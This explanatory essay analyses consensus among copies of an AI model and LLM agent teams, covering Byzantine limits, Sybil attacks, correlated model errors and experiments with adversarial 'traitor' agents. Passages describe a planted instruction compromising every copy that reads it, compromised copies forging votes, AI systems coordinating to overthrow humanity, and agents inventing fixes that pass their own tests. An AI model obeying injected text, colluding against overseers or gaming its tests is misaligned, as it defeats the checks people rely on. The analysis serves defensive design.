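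*On the Importance of Having an Identity or, is Consensus really Universal?* considers identical processes that communicate through shared memory and have access to a ready-made device for consensus. Even with this device, deterministic processes can't give themselves distinct names, because the device gives every process the same answer.

One way out is to let each copy make its own random choices. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest protocol, all members of the ring begin as active, and the election proceeds in phases:

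1. If a members are active, each of them becomes a candidate with probability 1/a.
2. Every candidate sends a token around the ring. By counting the tokens that pass, all members learn how many candidates there are.
3. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the phase is repeated with the same active members.

Two copies need two phases on average. This average rises only slightly as the ring grows, towards about 2.44, but each phase takes longer because the tokens have further to travel. As in Ben-Or's protocol, an endless run is possible but has probability zero.

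The random choices have to be independent. Copies that start from the same random seed will make the same choices and stay identical. Instructing a deterministic copy to "think of a random number" doesn't help either, since all the others will produce the same one. Picking a backup server had the opposite requirement, because the copies used a shared list of random numbers to stay coordinated. So designers have to decide for each choice whether the copies should share their randomness.

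The protocol also requires the copies to know how many there are, which may be difficult if a service starts and stops copies automatically. Itai and Rodeh show that the members of a ring can find its exact size if they have a fairly good estimate, such as "at least 600 and fewer than 1,200". If the upper limit is more than twice the lower one, no method that gives an answer and stops can keep the chance of error within a fixed bound for every possible size.

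Serial numbers are simpler, because the members only have to agree that the one with the smallest or largest number wins (*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, 2020). The bank's copies are numbered 1 to 1,000, so copy 1 can lead, and copy 2 can replace it if it crashes. The copies are then no longer strictly identical, because each has a different number among its inputs.

### Copies under one name

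Serial numbers also matter for agreement when some members may lie. The protocols for Byzantine faults rely on each member knowing who sent a message. If all 250 copies in a data centre send messages under the centre's name, other copies know which centre a message came from but not which copy sent it. In *Byzantine agreement with homonyms*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues (2013) call members that share a name homonyms and work out how many different names a group needs to reach agreement.

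Let ℓ be the number of names among n members, f of which may be compromised. Without signatures, and with n greater than 3f as before, the thresholds are:

- With a known limit on delays, agreement is possible exactly when ℓ > 3f.
- Under partial synchrony, it is possible exactly when ℓ > (n + 3f)/2.

The first threshold is the 3f + 1 bound, applied to names instead of members. The protocol treats all copies with the same name as a single member. The copies in each group first agree on a common state, which is easy if all of them are correct because they receive the same messages. A group that includes a compromised copy counts as faulty. So if the bank uses the names of its four data centres, it can tolerate one compromised copy out of 1,000. A second compromised copy in another centre would make half of the names faulty.

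The second threshold depends on n, so adding a correct copy can make agreement impossible. With four names and one compromised copy, a group of four can agree but a group of five can't. Suppose the five copies are named 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and copy 1 is compromised. Copy 2 and one copy named 4 have the input "cancel", while copy 3 and the other copy named 4 have "start". Messages between these two pairs are slow.

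Copy 1 behaves towards the first pair like a correct copy with the input "cancel". The first pair receives only "cancel" from names 1, 2 and 4, and nothing from name 3. As far as they can tell, copy 3 could be the faulty one and every correct copy could have the input "cancel", so they cancel. Copy 1 behaves towards the second pair as if its input were "start". That pair receives only "start" from names 1, 3 and 4, and nothing from name 2, so they start. This requires a copy named 4 in each pair, and a group of four would have only one.

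Agreement under partial synchrony requires at least 3f + 1 copies whose names no other copy uses. The table applies this to 1,000 copies, of which 10 may be compromised (f = 10). The second row covers the case where a compromised copy can send each recipient only one message per round and copies can count identical messages. In that case, more than f distinct names are enough.

| | Names needed with a known limit on delays | Names needed under partial synchrony |
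|---|---|---|
| Compromised copies can send any number of messages | 31 | 516 |
| Compromised copies can send each recipient one message per round | 11 | 11 |

In both rows, a compromised copy can use only its own name. This assumption may fail if designers store one secret key in the file from which every copy starts. *Homonyms with forgeable identifiers* covers synchronous systems in which compromised members can forge k of the ℓ names. Agreement is possible exactly when ℓ > 2f + k, or ℓ > f + k if members sign their messages and k of the signatures are forgeable. With 10 compromised copies and 50 forgeable names, the bank would need 71 names, or 61 with signatures. But if every copy holds the key to every name, k equals ℓ, and neither condition can be met even with one compromised copy.

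### Counting copies that cost little to start

The opposite problem arises when one attacker has many names. Suppose the bank lets any running copy of the model register and vote. An attacker who registers 500 extra names controls 500 of the 1,500 votes, exactly a third, which is already too many for a Byzantine protocol without further protection. The attacker doesn't need 500 running copies, since one program can send messages under all 500 names.

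Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* named the attack in which one member poses as many. Douceur points out that redundancy protects a system only if members that appear to be different really are different. Remote members can show this directly only by performing a task that one member couldn't perform for two. Conversation doesn't show it, because a single copy can converse under many names.

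Tests of computing power, storage or communication speed can limit the number of false names, but Douceur proves that the limits are weak. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest permitted member can always pass as 50 members. All members must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same computer to take the test as copy 1,001, then as copy 1,002, and so on without end.

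Letting accepted members vouch for new ones gives attackers more ways to get false names accepted. If a newcomer needs 50 members to vouch for it, 50 compromised members can admit as many false names as they like. Even an attacker with only the minimum resources can obtain 20 names from 1,000 correct members if those members don't coordinate their tests. The attacker passes the tests of one group of 50 under one name, then repeats this with each remaining group under a new name, and each group vouches for the name it tested.

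Douceur concludes that large systems need a trusted authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different member. This is easier for the bank than for an open network, because the bank decides which copies take part. It can list 1,000 public keys in advance, as the protocols with signatures require anyway, and refuse votes from anyone else. It should give each copy its key only after starting it. If someone duplicates a running copy together with its memory, both will have the same key and become homonyms.

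A system may also rely on an authority less obvious than a list of keys. Douceur mentions a storage system that identified members partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever assigned those addresses. A change to the address system could have undermined its security without any change to the storage system. The bank would face the same risk if it treated every process in its data centres as a separate, authorised copy, because any employee or program able to start processes there could create votes.

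### One flaw in every copy

Even a perfect list of keys shows only that the votes come from 1,000 different processes, not that those processes will fail independently. One flaw in the shared model can raise the number of compromised copies from 0 to n at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose the bank uses only 100 copies, so that a Byzantine protocol can tolerate 33 compromised ones. Each copy has a 5% chance of being compromised on a given night, independently of the others. The chance that at least 34 are compromised is then

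P(X ≥ 34) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), for k from 34 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 100. The result is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹, or one in eight quintillion. Now add a 1% chance that the model has a flaw through which an attacker can compromise every copy. The chance of at least 34 compromised copies rises to 1%, nearly 80 quadrillion times as high.

The flaw would be hard to notice in statistics about single copies, since the risk for each one rises only from 5% to 5.95%. Using 10,000 copies would make independent failures even less of a threat, but it wouldn't reduce the 1% chance that the model has the flaw. The bank also can't measure this chance by testing many copies, because a thousand copies of one model amount to a single trial.

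How many copies a flaw affects also depends on what they read. If an attacker plants an instruction in a record that only copy 803 reads, the instruction compromises only that copy, however vulnerable the model is. If the same instruction is in a document that all copies read, it may compromise all of them. Giving copies separate inputs makes it harder for them to act alike, but it limits the damage from a shared weakness.

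Consensus doesn't protect the bank from an error that all copies overlook, since a vote can correct a mistake only if most voters don't make it. Engineers have faced the same problem with hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate for safety.

### Programs written apart

The obvious remedy is to use members that differ. Engineers tried this with ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system takes a majority vote on the results. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

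Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million randomly generated inputs and compared their results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

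Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs if they failed independently. They did so on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one missed one of the two possible cases when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the programs that shared faults came from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to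 make the same errors.

Diversity would still have helped in their experiment. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any input, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Eight is also the most faults that a Byzantine protocol can tolerate among 27 members. If all 27 had been copies of the least reliable program, they would all have failed on the same 9,656 inputs. Knight and Leveson conclude only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, and they warn that their results may not extend to other programs.

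Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Testing may be unable to settle the dispute for life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates such systems require. The subject is topical again because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

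### Models trained apart

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models, where questions usually had ten possible answers, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

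Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Two related Llama models by Meta did so 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and architectures. If this pattern continues, replacing the bank's models with better ones will reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

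These rates show how often two models give the same answer when both fail on a question, but not how often both fail. A vote's accuracy depends on both rates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often went against it. Including weaker models may explain part of the gap between the vote and the best model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of shared errors alone.

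Shared errors also weaken the checks that models perform on each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect tended to be stronger for models from the same company. A copy checking another copy's work is an extreme case. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when models exchange answers, the most harmful of several sources with the same error rate is the one whose errors match the wrong answer that the receiving model is already most inclined to give.

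### What mixing models gains and costs

Suppose the bank divides its 100 copies equally among four models. Each copy still has its own 5% risk, and each model has a 1% chance of a flaw that compromises all 25 of its copies. The protocol can handle 33 compromised copies, so it can usually tolerate one such flaw. The table compares this arrangement with the earlier ones. In the last row, half of each model's 1% risk comes from a weakness that all four models share.

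| Group of 100 copies | Chance that at least 34 are compromised |
|---|---|
| One model, independent risks only | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One model, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 1% |
| Four models, each with its own 1% chance of a flaw | 0.11% |
| Four models, half of the 1% from a common weakness | 0.54% |

Under these assumptions, using four models reduces the risk to about a ninth if their flaws are independent, but only to about half if the models have much in common. Using three models would help much less, because one of them would have at least 34 copies, and a flaw in that model alone could push the number of faulty copies over the limit. The measurements of wrong answers suggest that assuming independence is too optimistic, but they come mostly from multiple-choice questions and don't show how often one attack would succeed against several models.

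Using different models can also make things worse if the decision must be unanimous. The chance that at least one of four models has a flaw is 3.9%, compared with 1% for a single model. The bank's rule lets any "cancel" vote call off the move, so a flaw in any one of the four could stop it. Mixed models therefore work better under a rule that tolerates a minority of bad votes.

The bank also loses the ability of identical copies to coordinate without messages. Four different models may read the same list of backup servers and each choose a different one, or disagree on what an ambiguous instruction means. A model can no longer predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. To compensate, the bank needs more detailed plans and more messages, which help only while the network works.

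A system could keep some of the advantages of both identical copies and different models by varying only the part that needs judgement. Different models would examine the accounts, while the same simple software on every machine would count votes, choose the leader and follow plans made in advance. An error in that software would still affect every copy, but the software is much smaller than a language model, and engineers can test it more thoroughly. Changing the instructions given to one model is cheaper than using several models but may achieve little. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which neither different prompts nor more randomness made up for the lack of variety in the code one model wrote.

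Some systems use diversity only to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area that ran on two separately written programs and switched to red if the results differed. The bank could similarly cancel the move whenever two different models disagree about the accounts. This would catch every mistake that only one of them makes, but it would also cancel some moves unnecessarily and miss cases where both make the same mistake. In the first collection Kim and colleagues studied, when two models both got a question wrong, comparing their answers would have revealed a problem only about 40% of the time.

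## Whether greater intelligence removes the limits

Several writers on advanced AI expect copies of one very capable mind to avoid most of the coordination problems of human organisations. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, software that imitates a person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. He argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A copy's values might change with experience, so after a short period of work the group would delete it and start a fresh copy from the same saved state. Any number of copies would then share the same motives. Shulman expected that, even without laws to force them, they would solve collective action problems, in which each member would gain by leaving the effort to others.

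In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. He expected workers copied from one trained emulation to coordinate a bit better than others, but saw no reason for this to extend to much larger scales. Copies that adapt to different tasks may also have no easy way to merge what they have learned.

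The impossibility proofs support Hanson here. The two generals already want the same thing, as do Lamport's loyal generals, but they fail because they have different evidence. Resetting copies could make agreement harder, because it erases not only any drift in a copy's values but also what the copy has seen and promised. Paxos is safe only if members remember their promises, so the group would have to store each promise outside the copy and give it to the replacement.

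In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a Google in which copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn. The copies exchange internal representations instead of words, so there is "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". No employees pursue their own interests at the company's expense. Patel gives himself a 25% chance of being roughly right.

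The proofs don't depend on misunderstandings or conflicting interests, so a firm could eliminate both and still face the same limits. An internal representation may carry far more information than a sentence, but the network can lose or delay it just as easily. But much of what Patel describes doesn't need consensus. Mega-Sundar can add each copy's lessons to its knowledge whenever they arrive. If it makes all the important decisions itself, the copies can agree by obeying it, as long as it keeps running and they can reach it.

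Though people sometimes cite Holden Karnofsky for the same expectation, his Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* assumes coordination and offers no evidence that AI systems would achieve it. The essay is about what would happen if they worked together to overthrow humanity. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this assumes fluid, perhaps superhuman, coordination across the whole population of AI systems.

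### Programming as a consensus problem

In *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan argues that several impossibility results hold however capable the models are. She was responding to colleagues who had told her not to bother with new tools for coordinating agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps), because the next generation of models would coordinate well without them.

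Her argument begins with a prompt P, such as "an app to track recipes". Many different programs fit it, and she calls the set of them Φ(P). If n agents each write one component, φ₁ to φₙ, the result works only if some single program φ in Φ(P) fits all the components. Gopinathan treats this as a consensus problem. She then argues that two theorems apply:

- Agents may take any length of time to read a message, because they first finish their reasoning or wait for a tool. They may also crash, or start a tool that never stops. These are the conditions of the FLP theorem.
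- An agent that misunderstands the prompt works against the others, so it counts as a Byzantine member. If too many agents misunderstand, consensus is impossible.

Agents that interpret an ambiguous prompt in the same way agree without exchanging a message, so ambiguity alone doesn't make agreement difficult. Identical copies without randomness would do this if they saw only the prompt. Agreement becomes difficult when they learn or choose different things as they work. In Gopinathan's example, one agent chooses a library for network requests, and the agent that combines the components has to organise the app around that choice. The designers could have specified the library in advance, but they can't specify everything because, as she points out, a description that left no choices open would already be a program.

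She also considers a supervisor that decides which changes enter the shared code. She objects that agents must then redo or discard work that conflicts with the accepted changes. This is wasteful, but it doesn't make agreement impossible. If the supervisor never crashes and every message arrives, the agents can reach consensus by accepting its choices. The FLP theorem becomes relevant again when the supervisor may crash and the agents have to replace it. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter on the post reported that a supervisor worked well for a team of three or four agents but was already becoming a bottleneck.

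### Slow and crashed agents

The FLP theorem shows that if a member might crash, some permitted run never reaches a decision, so a protocol can't guarantee even an eventual decision. This is stronger than Gopinathan's statement that the theorem rules out a guarantee of consensus "in bounded time". If messages can take any length of time, no protocol that depends on them can guarantee a decision by a fixed deadline, even if nobody ever crashes.

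She also describes safety as producing software that meets the user's specification, whereas the theorem's safety condition requires only that no two members decide differently.

As an example of agents failing to agree, she describes two that keep reversing each other's design decisions. This resembles two Paxos members blocking each other's proposals, but it is weak evidence that the theorem explains the failure, because agents without an agreed procedure can behave this way even when every message arrives immediately and nothing can crash.

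The most direct objection on Hacker News is that agents can use randomness. Gopinathan states the theorem for deterministic systems but then applies it to every system of agents, although language models usually make random choices. The commenter cites Ben-Or's protocol, in which members flip coins and reach a decision with probability 1, but doubts that several agents' coins would be independent. Coins that tend to match would help, since Ben-Or's members can decide once their votes agree. Predictable coins would be a bigger problem, because whoever controls the message delays could exploit them, but ordinary software can supply unpredictable numbers. The objection is therefore right about FLP, although random choices don't guarantee a decision by a set time or remove the limits on lost messages or compromised members.

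Designers can also set a time limit for each step of a job. Another commenter mentions Temporal, a workflow engine that supports this. Gopinathan herself names partial synchrony as the standard way around the theorem. But a time limit only determines when the engine gives up on a slow agent, which then counts towards the number of crashes the group can tolerate. The commenter adds that an agent may produce a different result when the engine restarts it. If other agents have already used the first result, the components may no longer fit together. The engine can avoid this by saving each result before any other agent sees it.

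As another remedy, Gopinathan suggests that agents sharing a machine could use the operating system's list of running processes to see which agents are still alive. She notes in a footnote that an agent stuck in an endless tool call would still be on the list. For the purposes of the theorem this agent has crashed, but the others would never suspect that it had. They could instead suspect any agent that has made no visible progress for some time. They would sometimes wrongly suspect a working agent, but they can still reach consensus despite such mistakes.

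### Misread prompts

The post also misstates the Byzantine bound as n > 3f + 1. The correct condition is n > 3f, or equivalently n ≥ 3f + 1. Gopinathan's version would require at least five agents to tolerate one faulty member, but Lamport's algorithm does it with four. Just afterwards, she correctly says that consensus is impossible if more than (n − 1)/3 agents misunderstand the prompt.

Even the correct bound doesn't apply to most misunderstandings, because its proof relies on a faulty member being able to tell different members different things. An agent that has misread a prompt usually puts one wrong component into the shared code, where everyone sees the same file. If nobody can tamper with that code, a group can reach agreement as long as more than half its members are correct.

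An unusual interpretation may not be a fault. If the prompt allows two designs and one agent prefers the less popular one, that agent is a correct member with a different input, and no theorem limits how many such members a group can have.

Agreement among the correct agents is also not enough to produce a working app. Byzantine protocols require nothing of faulty members, but Gopinathan's formula requires every component to fit the same program. Suppose four agents build the recipe app and one writes a search page for a different kind of app. The other three can agree on everything and still have no usable search page until another agent notices the mistake and replaces the page. Gopinathan acknowledges that the analogy starts to break down for voting, because there are too many possible programs for voting to decide much.

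Her proposed remedy is external checks, such as tests and formal verification. An agent whose component fails a test can stop or try again, which turns a misunderstanding into a crash instead of a Byzantine fault. With 1,000 copies and uncertain delays, this would raise the number of faults the group can tolerate from 333 to 499. It works only for mistakes that the tests catch. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026), the distributed systems researcher Christopher Meiklejohn warns of agents that invent a plausible fix that passes their own tests, and of other agents then building on it. If an agent writes its tests from the same misreading as its code, the tests won't reveal the problem.

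Another commenter on Hacker News objected that the theorems apply equally to people, who have nevertheless built huge projects such as Linux. This is a good answer to the claim that agents can't build large systems, but Gopinathan doesn't make that claim. She says that people already ship real software with agents, and that they resolve coordination problems with improvised methods, without knowing what those methods guarantee. She concedes that waiting for better models may be the best approach. She writes that "Smarter agents may shrink the constants in our algorithms", but says they can't remove the bounds.

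### Why the proof has no place for ability

The proof of the FLP theorem shows why she is right about the bounds. Fischer and colleagues describe each member by a transition function, a rule that determines the member's next state and outgoing messages from its current state and an incoming message. The definition allows unlimited memory and doesn't require that a computer could calculate the function, so the proof covers even a member that can answer every mathematical question instantly.

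The proof depends only on what members can observe. A more intelligent member has a better transition function, but the proof covers every possible one.

In the FLP model, even a highly intelligent copy cannot tell whether another copy has crashed or is only slow, because it has no information that distinguishes the two. If it read that a storm had cut the power to the other data centre, it might infer that the copy there had crashed. But it would be using information that the model excludes, so the theorem would no longer describe its situation.

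### What ability can change

A better model can still make bad runs much rarer, because the theorems don't determine how often they occur. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 30% chance of misunderstanding its task, independently of the others. A protocol that tolerates 33 faulty copies will face too many on 22% of nights. If a better model reduces each copy's risk to 20%, this happens on only 0.07% of nights. The limit is still 33, but the group rarely exceeds it. The benefit would be much smaller if the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

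Better predictions of delay also help. If the bank allows every leader five minutes to answer, the other copies wait five minutes whenever a leader crashes. If it allows five seconds, they may replace leaders that are still working on a hard problem. A copy that can judge the difficulty of the leader's problem can choose a suitable limit each time. It will sometimes be wrong, but a protocol such as Paxos stays safe when that happens.

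Planning ahead can make up for some missing messages. In the earlier example of two copies that had each checked half of the accounts, a good planner could find the best rule rather than the obvious one. But no plan could match a single copy that had seen both halves, because matching it would take information the two copies can't exchange.

Greater intelligence may help most in redesigning tasks so that they need less agreement. Meiklejohn watched two instances of the coding agent Claude Code work on separate copies of the same project. Each wrote a different database change and gave it the next free number, 267. The files had the same name, and the second silently overwrote the first. Both instances had made a sensible choice given what they could see. A more farsighted agent might have put a random number in the filename so that the two didn't have to agree on a name. They would still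 have to agree on an order if one change depended on the other.

Meiklejohn's own research concerns data structures that do this systematically. Members can update them separately and merge the changes in any order with the same result. He is unsure how well such techniques will work with language models, which can invent facts or lose track of their context. He adds in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8* that many programming tasks have turned out not to need coordination between agents.

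The bank could similarly redesign its move to transfer each account separately and keep a reliable record of which system holds it. Only the copies responsible for the same account would then have to agree. If 250 copies failed to start, some customers would stay on the old system for another night, but the bank wouldn't have two contradictory sets of records.

### Breaking signatures

More intelligence can also make agreement harder by giving attackers new abilities. Some protocols rely on digital signatures, which work only as long as nobody can calculate a member's secret key from its public key in a reasonable time. The impossibility proofs, by contrast, hold however fast the members can calculate.

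If a very capable model discovered a way to calculate the secret keys, the bank's correct copies would gain nothing, because they have no reason to forge votes. But the compromised copy 803 could sign "start" in the name of 500 others. Even if the copies could recognise senders in other ways, they could tolerate only 333 compromised copies with a known limit on delays, down from 499. If they relied on signatures alone to identify one another, a single attacker could impersonate all of them. The bank might then have to connect its machines by direct lines or adopt a type of signature that the model can't break.

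### The email game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that deeper reasoning can hinder coordination even without an adversary. His players are willing to take risks, unlike the two generals, who never attack unless each is sure the other will too.

In a version for two of the bank's copies, A and B, the move is safe on half of all nights, and only A learns whether tonight is one of them. If it is, A's mail program automatically sends B a message. B's program confirms it, A's program confirms the confirmation, and so on until the network loses a message. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each copy sees only the messages it receives, then decides whether to start the move or cancel. A copy that cancels scores 0. A copy that starts gains 10 points if the move is safe and the other copy also starts, and otherwise loses 20.

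Suppose both copies reason perfectly:

1. If the move is unsafe, A cancels.
2. If B receives no message, the move is almost certainly unsafe, so B cancels.
3. If the move is safe but A hears nothing back, the network has lost either A's message or B's confirmation. A's message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, at 50.25%, because B confirms only if that message arrives. If it was lost, B cancels. By starting, A would therefore lose 20 points slightly more than half the time and gain at most 10 otherwise, an average loss of about 5 points. A cancels.
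4. If B has sent a confirmation and hears nothing more, it reasons about A in the same way and cancels.

The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so neither copy ever starts. An average of 99 messages arrive on safe nights, and both copies still cancel. Two simpler copies that each started after receiving one message would both start on 98% of safe nights.

Rubinstein found the result paradoxical. He doubted that real people would hold back after so many messages, since they don't usually reason by mathematical induction. The economist Tomasz Strzalecki showed in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) that players who follow such reasoning for only a limited number of steps can coordinate once enough messages have arrived.

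Perfect reasoners can also coordinate if the mail programs send fewer messages. Suppose A's program sends only one message and B's never replies. A then has no missing confirmation to worry about, and there is a 99% chance that B has received the message. If B starts whenever the message arrives, A gains an average of 9.7 points by starting on a safe night. B knows this, so it has good reason to start when the message arrives.

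The outcome also depends on the scoring. Rubinstein's players each care about their own score, and a player who cancels loses nothing if the other starts alone. When copies share a goal, a lone start is equally bad for both. Suppose they plan that A will start on every safe night and B will start if it has received at least one message. If A hears no confirmation, starting still loses an average of about 5 points, but cancelling now loses about 10, because B may already have received the message and started. A therefore keeps to the plan. The copies average 9.7 points on safe nights, although A still starts alone on 1% of those nights. If the bank scored each copy only on its own lone starts, the copies would have a reason to abandon the plan.

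## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The proofs show what no group can guarantee, but not how well language models do when agreement is possible. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with a game that should be easy. Four, eight or sixteen copies of one model had to agree on a whole number. The model was either the 8-billion or the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Every copy started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer it to any other. The copies communicated in rounds, and every message arrived on time. In each round, every copy sent everyone a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue.

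A game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. Berdoz and colleagues counted the result as valid consensus if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

In 600 games without any traitor, the agents reached valid consensus only 41.6% of the time. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of games when told that every agent was honest, but when told that there might be traitors, it succeeded in 59.1% and took about twice as long.

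Agents running a few lines of code would have won all of these games. Every agent sees the same numbers in the first round, so each could adopt the smallest one and vote to stop.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to a group of eight honest agents, all using the larger model, and ran 25 games with each number of traitors. A traitor could propose any number and argue for it, but had to send everyone the same message. Even one traitor made agreement collapse. Most failures were games in which time ran out, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number.

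The rules of the game explain part of this. The honest agents had to vote on whether they had reached consensus among themselves, without knowing who was honest. If eight proposals match and one differs, the exception may come from a traitor or from an honest agent that hasn't switched yet, and waiting seems safer. When three or four traitors voted to continue, the two-thirds rule required all eight honest agents to vote to stop in the same round, so one hesitant agent could prolong the game. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent about whether winning required every agent to propose the same number or only the honest ones. An agent that followed the stricter version would wait for the traitors to agree as well.

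The requirement that the number come from an honest agent is also stricter than the usual validity condition. If nine agents announce nine different numbers and then all behave correctly, nobody can tell which number is the traitor's, so no protocol can guarantee that the group won't choose it. Therefore only the games without traitors show that the models failed to achieve something a protocol could guarantee.

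### Discarding the extremes

Software can do part of this work for the agents by filtering the numbers they receive. Suppose seven agents each hold a number and want to bring their numbers closer together, but up to two of them are traitors. In every round, each agent sorts the seven numbers it has, discards the two lowest and the two highest, and moves to the midpoint between the smallest and largest that remain.

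Say the five honest agents hold 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26. Both traitors tell some of them "1" and the others "49".

| | Agents that hear "1" twice | Agents that hear "49" twice |
|---|---|---|
| All seven numbers | 1, 1, 20, 22, 23, 25, 26 | 20, 22, 23, 25, 26, 49, 49 |
| Numbers left after discarding | 20, 22, 23 | 23, 25, 26 |
| New number | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| New number without discarding | 13.5 | 34.5 |

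The honest agents' numbers were up to 6 apart and are now 3 apart. Without the filter, they would be 21 apart. If fewer than a third of the agents are traitors, this rule at least halves the largest gap each round, so numbers between 0 and 50 are within 1 of each other after six rounds.

Computer scientists call this approximate agreement. Dolev, Lynch and three co-authors published algorithms for it in 1986. It works for clock times and sensor readings, where nearly equal values are good enough. It doesn't work for deciding whether the bank's copies start or cancel, because there is no option between the two.

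The limit of a third is easy to see with six agents, two of them traitors. Suppose two honest agents hold 20 and the other two hold 30. The traitors tell the first pair "20" and the second pair "30". After each honest agent discards the two lowest and two highest numbers, the first pair has only 20s left and the second pair only 30s. Neither pair changes its number, and the traitors can repeat this forever.

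Anand and Pappas (*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 2026) tried the filter on 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The copies had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 within a fixed number of rounds, and any common number counted as success. Some adversaries had instructions to pull the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones. In theory, 15 honest agents can agree despite up to seven adversaries, because tolerating seven requires a total of at least 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 agents.

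The unfiltered agents often failed with far fewer. In the filtered version, software removed the extreme numbers before the model saw them, and the model then chose its next number freely. The table shows how often all honest agents ended with the same number in one set of tests, with ten trials per entry. The temperature setting controls how random a model's choices are.

| Temperature | No adversaries, no filter | Two adversaries, no filter | Two adversaries, filter | Four adversaries, no filter | Four adversaries, filter |
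|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

These failures don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists. Anand and Pappas note that a model that follows its own judgement isn't running that protocol. Giving the agents more rounds didn't help much. With six or nine adversaries and no filter, they succeeded at most once in ten trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30.

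Ten trials are too few for precise comparisons. At a temperature of 0.5, the success rate with two adversaries and no filter ranged from 10% to 70% across tests and did not rise steadily as the agents got more rounds. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. Still, the difference between filtered and unfiltered groups is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

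Designers rarely know the exact number of adversaries, so Anand and Pappas tested a filter that always discarded the six highest and six lowest numbers. Even with no adversaries, the agents agreed in all ten trials with this filter, compared with six out of ten without it. Discarding twelve of about fifteen numbers leaves each agent with only a few from the middle, so the software has already removed most of the disagreement.

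More surprisingly, the filter kept working with more than seven adversaries. Anand and Pappas explain that beyond the theoretical limit, some adversary can defeat the group, but not every adversary will. Their adversaries proposed numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter removes. Each adversary also sent everyone the same number, so it couldn't keep two groups on different numbers as in the example with 20 and 30. When eight adversaries are divided between high and low numbers, discarding eight numbers at each end is more than enough to remove all of theirs. An adversary that proposed numbers within the honest agents' range could get past the filter.

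In another test, each agent could hear from only some of the others. The network had so many connections that the agents usually agreed even without the filter, which added little. This held with up to four adversaries, the most that theory allows for that network.

### Groups with more than a third faulty

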